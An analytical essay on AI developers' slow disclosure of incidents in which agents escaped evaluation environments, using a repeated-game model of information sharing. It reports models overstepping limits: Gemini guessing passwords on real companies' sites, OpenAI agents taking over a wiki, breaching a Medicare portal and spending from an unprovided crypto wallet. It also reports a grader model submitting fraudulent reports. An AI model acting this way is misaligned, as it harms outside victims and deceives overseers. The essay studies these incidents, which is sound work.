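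Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. According to McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, Google then made sure the three companies knew and reportedly told federal authorities. It made no public statement until The Wall Street Journal approached it, and confirmed the intrusions on September 18. Anthropic had gone public on July 30. The four customers took seven weeks to disclose what their vendor now calls one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

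Google said Gemini had taken real websites for part of the exercise, a case of "mistaken identity", and had stopped each time once it realized its error. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model "acted appropriately". Google therefore did not consider the episode misalignment, in which a model does things its developer did not want, and saw no need to tell the public. Adkins added that Google's security team has long reported problems in other people's systems, "even if it's as simple as a weak password". Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which summarizes The Verge's coverage, notes that Adkins did not explain why breaking into third parties' systems was not misalignment.

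Gemini seems to have behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7, which carried on against a real company. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and guessing passwords on a stranger's website is an attack even if the model then stops. Outsiders can also check little of Google's account, because the company has named neither the victims nor the version of Gemini, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic's first reading of its own incidents was similarly mild, but a closer look at the transcripts did not support it.

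Even if Google is right about Gemini, its reasoning concerns only the model. "Mistaken identity" on an open network is an evaluation-infrastructure failure even if the model behaves well afterward. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security firm Corridor, told the Journal that Google seemed to be trying to "hide behind the norms that have been created in vulnerability disclosure". Those norms apply when someone finds a flaw in another company's product. The three companies may well have had weak passwords, but other developers needed to know about the fault in Google's own test.

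Google's silence probably did little direct harm. Irregular had already warned its other customers and says it had fixed the network before July 30. Google may also have told its rivals privately. If it didn't, they missed a comparison that could help explain why Gemini stopped in an environment where another model had kept going.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI now publishes far more than Google, though it too needed outside pressure. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers that OpenAI's agents had taken over as a message board. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It published the framework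 on September 16 and conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

By October 16 the disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model paid for something during a test with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

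OpenAI classifies these incidents as misalignment, but some also offer lessons about test environments. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government statistics site and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader did not consistently penalize this behavior, marking some of the resulting answers wrong and others right. In the most recent case, on October 6, a model serving as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. Any competitor that uses models as graders would want to know about both cases.

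OpenAI was also slow to reach one victim. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on October 12 that a similar breach in Britain was likely, "if not inevitable", according to Bot Mutiny. It is unclear whether OpenAI's agent was in a test, a training run or ordinary use, so the case is better evidence of how quickly OpenAI notifies victims than of problems in its test environments.

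A company can disclose an event three months after it happened because it didn't know about it sooner, or because it knew and didn't tell. Much of OpenAI's delay came from not knowing. Google's delay had both causes, since it learned what had happened in May only when a vendor called in July. The difference matters for remedies, because rewarding disclosure doesn't help if a company hasn't looked for failures, and penalizing nondisclosure may discourage it from looking.

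### What candor costs

Blame is the most immediate risk of disclosure. OpenAI gave a detailed account of its agents' escapes at a security conference in Las Vegas in early August, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it an "explosive finale" to two weeks of revelations. Counting cases also makes companies that disclose failures look worse than those that don't. OpenAI has 19 published cases and Google has one episode with three victims, but OpenAI has been searching its records and publishing the results, so the counts are weak evidence of whose models or tests are safer.

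Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits, as California's case against OpenAI shows. But OpenAI's silence would not have kept that attack secret, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI said anything.

Proposed laws can follow a disclosure quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act came on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so soon that its sponsors had probably started writing it earlier and saw a good moment to introduce it. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years. TechSpot links growing fear of the technology to the summer's incidents and to warnings from AI developers themselves. Laws like these would apply to every developer, so when a company publishes a frightening failure, its rivals bear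 some of the consequences and may privately wish it had kept quiet.

The effect on customers is harder to measure. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary data breaches. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that breached companies lost an average of about 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. Those companies had failed to protect systems their customers depend on, whereas a customer who uses an AI model to write software may not care much that an earlier version got out of a test range.

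Finally, a warning helps competitors. It can save them weeks of searching that the sender had to pay for.

Most of these drawbacks come from publicity. A confidential message to five rivals doesn't attract news coverage by itself, although it may leak or a court may order the company to produce it. Google's reasons for not telling the public would have been even weaker reasons for not telling OpenAI.

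### What a company gets in return

A company that speaks first can describe the event in its own terms, but Google gave up that chance. A short post at the end of July could have made the story mainly about Google's model stopping when others had not. Instead, McKay's headline in September was about Google "only admitting that now", and TechSpot's was about the company keeping the matter quiet for months.

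Companies earn some credit for openness, though perhaps not much. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called OpenAI's framework "a step in the right direction" and thought it could push other developers to adopt similar practices (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). Su also noted that the process is internal and voluntary, so OpenAI can still leave cases out. OpenAI may gain more from shaping an industry-wide standard for such disclosures. None exists yet, and OpenAI hopes to develop one with other developers and regulators, who would start from OpenAI's categories.

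The most practical gain from disclosing a failure is a warning in return. Eight days after its July disclosure, OpenAI received one from Irregular. But the difficulty with any voluntary exchange is that a company can also receive warnings without sending any.

### Six companies with one lesson each

A simple game illustrates the difficulty. Suppose six companies each learn one lesson per quarter. A company that shares its lesson loses 4, counting staff time, legal risk, embarrassment and the help it gives competitors. Each of the other five companies gains 2. With these invented numbers, sharing benefits the group as a whole, because the others gain 10 in total and the sender loses 4.

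| Other companies that share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 |

A company always gets 4 more by withholding than by sharing. If the six companies play only once and care only about their own payoffs, they all withhold and each gets 0, although each would get 6 if they all shared.

The companies meet again every quarter, however, so they can threaten to stop. Suppose that once anyone withholds, all sharing ends for good. Let *d*, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 next period is worth today. A company that keeps sharing gets

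6 + 6*d* + 6*d*² + … = 6 / (1 − *d*).

A company that withholds gets 10 now and nothing afterward. Sharing is at least as good if 6 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 10, which means *d* ≥ 0.4, and only a very impatient company would have a lower *d*.

This assumes that the others always notice. Suppose instead that they find out about a withheld lesson with probability *p* in each period. Withholding once saves 4. With probability *p* it also costs the company all its future gains from sharing, which are worth 6*d* / (1 − *d*) today. The company shares if

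4 ≤ *p* × 6*d* / (1 − *d*), or *p* ≥ (2/3) × (1 − *d*) / *d*.

If *d* is 0.8, the future gains are worth 24 and *p* must be at least 4/24, or about 0.17. A company that plans to withhold every quarter until someone catches it faces the same threshold. Its expected total is 10 / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*)), which exceeds 6 / (1 − *d*) only when *p* is below this threshold.

So the others would need to find about one withheld lesson in six. That sounds achievable, but the required probability rises quickly with the cost of sharing. If the cost is *c*, it is *c* / (10 − *c*) × (1 − *d*) / *d*.

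| Cost to the sender | Required *p* if *d* = 0.6 | If *d* = 0.8 | If *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 8 | Impossible | 1.00 | 0.44 |

At a discount factor of 0.8, doubling the cost from 4 to 8 means that the others must catch every single case.

### What the game leaves out

Real lessons differ in how much sharing them costs the company, and the company knows the cost before it decides. With *d* at 0.8 and other quarters as before, it will share a lesson if doing so costs at most 24*p*, where *p* is the probability of detection. At a *p* of 0.17, that limit is about 4. Even if detection were certain, the company would withhold any lesson that costs more than 24 to share. An exchange could therefore be full of jailbreaks and small configuration errors and contain none of the failures that matter most.

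The game also includes only the six companies' gains and losses. Sharing a lesson might leave the sender 12 worse off and the other five 10 better off in total, so the companies as a group would do better to keep it private. If sharing it would also spare an outsider like Hugging Face a loss of 50, people outside the group have a strong interest in its release. No amount of trust among the companies would fix this, because withholding the lesson is sensible when they consider only their own interests.

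Another omission makes sharing look less worthwhile than it is. When a rival's model attacks someone, the resulting fear and regulation hurt the whole industry, so a developer that prevents the attack also benefits. If the sender gained 1 for each warned rival that avoided trouble, it would gain 5 and lose 4 by sending a lesson, so it would share even without a threat. Developers that expect the next incident to bring a harsh law should find this persuasive.

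In the game, every company has a lesson to share each quarter, so a silent company must be withholding one. In practice it may have found nothing, and ending the sharing permanently in response would be foolish. A milder punishment can be enough to deter withholding. If the others always notice, a company suspended for one quarter loses 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is more than the 4 it saved by withholding. If they notice half the time, a two-quarter suspension is enough.

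The discount factor may also be too high, because it has to include the chance that the exchange will still matter next quarter. If a company sees a 30% chance each quarter that one developer will pull far ahead or that a law will replace the exchange, its *d* is at most 0.7, and the required probability rises to about 0.29. People who expect AI to transform the world within a year or two may not put much value on a rival's goodwill in 2028.

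### Two older models of sharing

Economists studied this problem when the security centers were new. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that decide how much to spend on security and can learn from one another's spending. Each company spends less when the others share, because it gets part of its protection from them. Security can still improve, since the same protection costs less. But without some further incentive, each company tries to use what the others have learned while holding back its own knowledge, and they all invest too little.

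Companies in the six-company game receive lessons without having to look for them, but a real developer has to read transcripts and test networks to find a fault. If it expects Anthropic to search 481 million transcripts and send out the result, it may search fewer of its own. A sharing agreement could therefore leave fewer lessons to share. Members should promise to do a minimum amount of searching as well as to report what they find.

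Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They modeled two companies that compete on price, and found that sharing security information and investing in security reinforce each other. They also found that sharing is more valuable when the companies' products are closer substitutes. In their model, better security also attracts customers, so both companies can gain even though sharing helps a competitor.

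The leading AI models are fairly close substitutes, so on this account their developers should be good candidates for an exchange. But the result depends on customers noticing, and although customers can value better protection of their own data, they rarely learn whether a developer's test range was sealed. For failures of this kind, the free-riding that Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn describe seems more likely, unless customers or governments start asking about test environments.

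### Reciprocity and its limits

The simplest remedy is to share only with companies that share. If one of the six withholds, the other five can exclude it and continue, and each still gets 4 × 2 − 4 = 4 per quarter. Each would lose 2 by excluding it but 6 by ending the exchange, so the threat of exclusion is easier to believe.

But excluding a developer also leaves its test ranges unrepaired, and its models may then attack people outside the dispute. A responsible group would therefore keep sending urgent checks to everyone. Suppose those checks make up half the value of the exchange. An excluded company would then receive 5 per quarter without sharing anything, only 1 less than a full member. At a discount factor of 0.8, losing 1 per quarter forever is worth 4 today, exactly what the company saves by withholding once. Exclusion would deter it only if the others caught every case.

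Limiting warnings to companies that share their own is therefore unsafe. Reciprocity works best for extras, such as detailed analysis, help from another company's engineers or comparisons of failure rates.

### Making it cheaper to speak

Immunity reduces what a company loses by sharing. In the game, cutting that loss from 4 to 2 lowers the required detection probability from 0.17 to 0.06, a large effect for a modest legal change. Pilots who report promptly get leniency, which both protects and rewards them, but AI developers have no equivalent. An AI version should cover the warning a developer shares, but not the event itself.

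Legal immunity would not have helped much with Google, which gave no sign of fearing legal action. It also can't remove the embarrassment of disclosing a failure. It would help most at a company where engineers want to send a warning but lawyers object.

A mandatory minimum report reduces embarrassment because no company stands out by sending one. It could include only the fault, the products affected and how to check for the fault, and companies could send it to other developers and affected vendors within a few business days. Under current laws, reports go to governments instead, and the reporting thresholds exclude most of these faults.

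A mandate also needs a penalty large enough to change what companies do. Suppose the chance of discovery is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.8. The threat of losing the exchange then counts for 2.4, less than the 4 that a company saves by withholding. A fine of 16, four times the saving, would make up the difference. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer that could face it. At the same 0.1 chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which may be less than the legal fees for arguing about the disclosure.

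Companies can't report failures they have avoided learning about, so a duty to report should come with a duty to test the network before each evaluation and to search a set share of transcripts afterward. OpenAI's late discoveries suggest that the duty to test and search would produce more lessons than the duty to report.

### Making silence easier to discover

Google changed course after a newspaper approached it with its findings, and OpenAI did so after researchers reconstructed its wiki posts from the edit history. But journalists and volunteers can't reliably detect failures in evaluation infrastructure. In these two cases they found traces that agents had left on other people's websites, and a broken grader doesn't leave such traces.

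Outside access to transcripts raises the probability of discovery. If an assessor examines a random 10% of a developer's evaluations and recognizes every fault in them, *p* is 0.1, still short of 0.17. If there is also an independent 10% chance that an employee or a journalist reveals the fault, *p* rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Several weak checks can therefore exceed 0.17 together even when each falls short alone, provided they don't all miss the same faults.

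An assessor who finds a fault can tell whether the company withheld it only by seeing when staff first noticed it and whom they warned. The company could keep a dated log of faults found and warnings sent, and let the assessor compare it with the transcripts. The assessor could then publish the share of known faults that the company warned others about, without describing any of them. The access terms that OpenAI and Anthropic granted this fall include rights to redact, so this figure should be exempt.

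Whistleblower protection is easy to provide and probably helps, especially with faults that staff noticed and managers ignored. SB 53 already protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to managers. An engineer who told a neutral host that a test range was open would have trouble showing either such a danger or a violation. Legislators could extend the protection to technical reports about test environments sent to a designated host. Developers can already promise the same protection in employment contracts.

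### Insurers and customers

Insurers could reward sharing with lower premiums, much as the nuclear operators' mutual insurer does for highly rated plants. An insurer that covers several developers also has a reason to spread warnings, since the same fault could lead to several claims. But it will hear mainly about events that might produce a claim, so it won't learn of most near misses and broken graders. Liability policies also often forbid the insured company from admitting fault without the insurer's consent. A developer should have its insurer agree in advance that a factual warning to peers does not count as an admission, so that the insurer doesn't have to approve each warning.

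Large customers, such as a government department or a bank, could require their AI suppliers to join an exchange and certify each year that they have shared the faults they found. On their own, customers will mostly ask for notice of problems that affect them, which would not include a test range that isn't isolated from outside systems. Governments are the most likely to ask for more, because they also have to deal with the harm when a model attacks someone else.

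The developer's contracts with evaluators may matter more than either. In July, Irregular told every relevant lab about the fault, so no lab had to decide whether to warn its competitors. A contract that requires the vendor to notify all affected customers within two business days takes that decision away from the company with the most to lose. This works only for faults in shared products. The vendor may also have its own reasons to stay silent, so the contract should give the developer the right to send the warning if the vendor doesn't.

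### Is antitrust a pretext?

Some critics of the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption think it is a cover for other aims. Companies that blame antitrust law for their silence about failures may also have other motives, and there is some evidence for this. Antitrust law does not stop a company from publishing an account of its own mistakes, yet Google did not publish one in July, and OpenAI did not publish the wiki episode until outsiders had. Google said this was because its model had behaved well, while OpenAI blamed the lack of a systematic approach. OpenAI also said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety without needing a waiver.

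Meserole, however, testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members limited even their discussions of distillation on antitrust grounds. He was describing real legal advice, and the private lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement will make that advice more cautious. If an engineer wants to call a rival, a lawyer may well object out of sincere concern about antitrust.

No public evidence shows a developer hiding a faulty test by citing antitrust law while knowing that it doesn't apply, as the word "pretext" implies. Antitrust fear is better understood as a small added deterrent to private sharing, decisive mainly when a company has little wish to share anyway. In the game, if this fear accounts for 1 of the 4 units of deterrent, removing it lowers the required detection probability from 0.17 to about 0.11. That is worth doing, but most of the deterrent would remain.

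A company that says antitrust concerns prevent it from sending its rivals a network check can post the same check on its website. If it declines to do that too, it has some other reason for keeping quiet.
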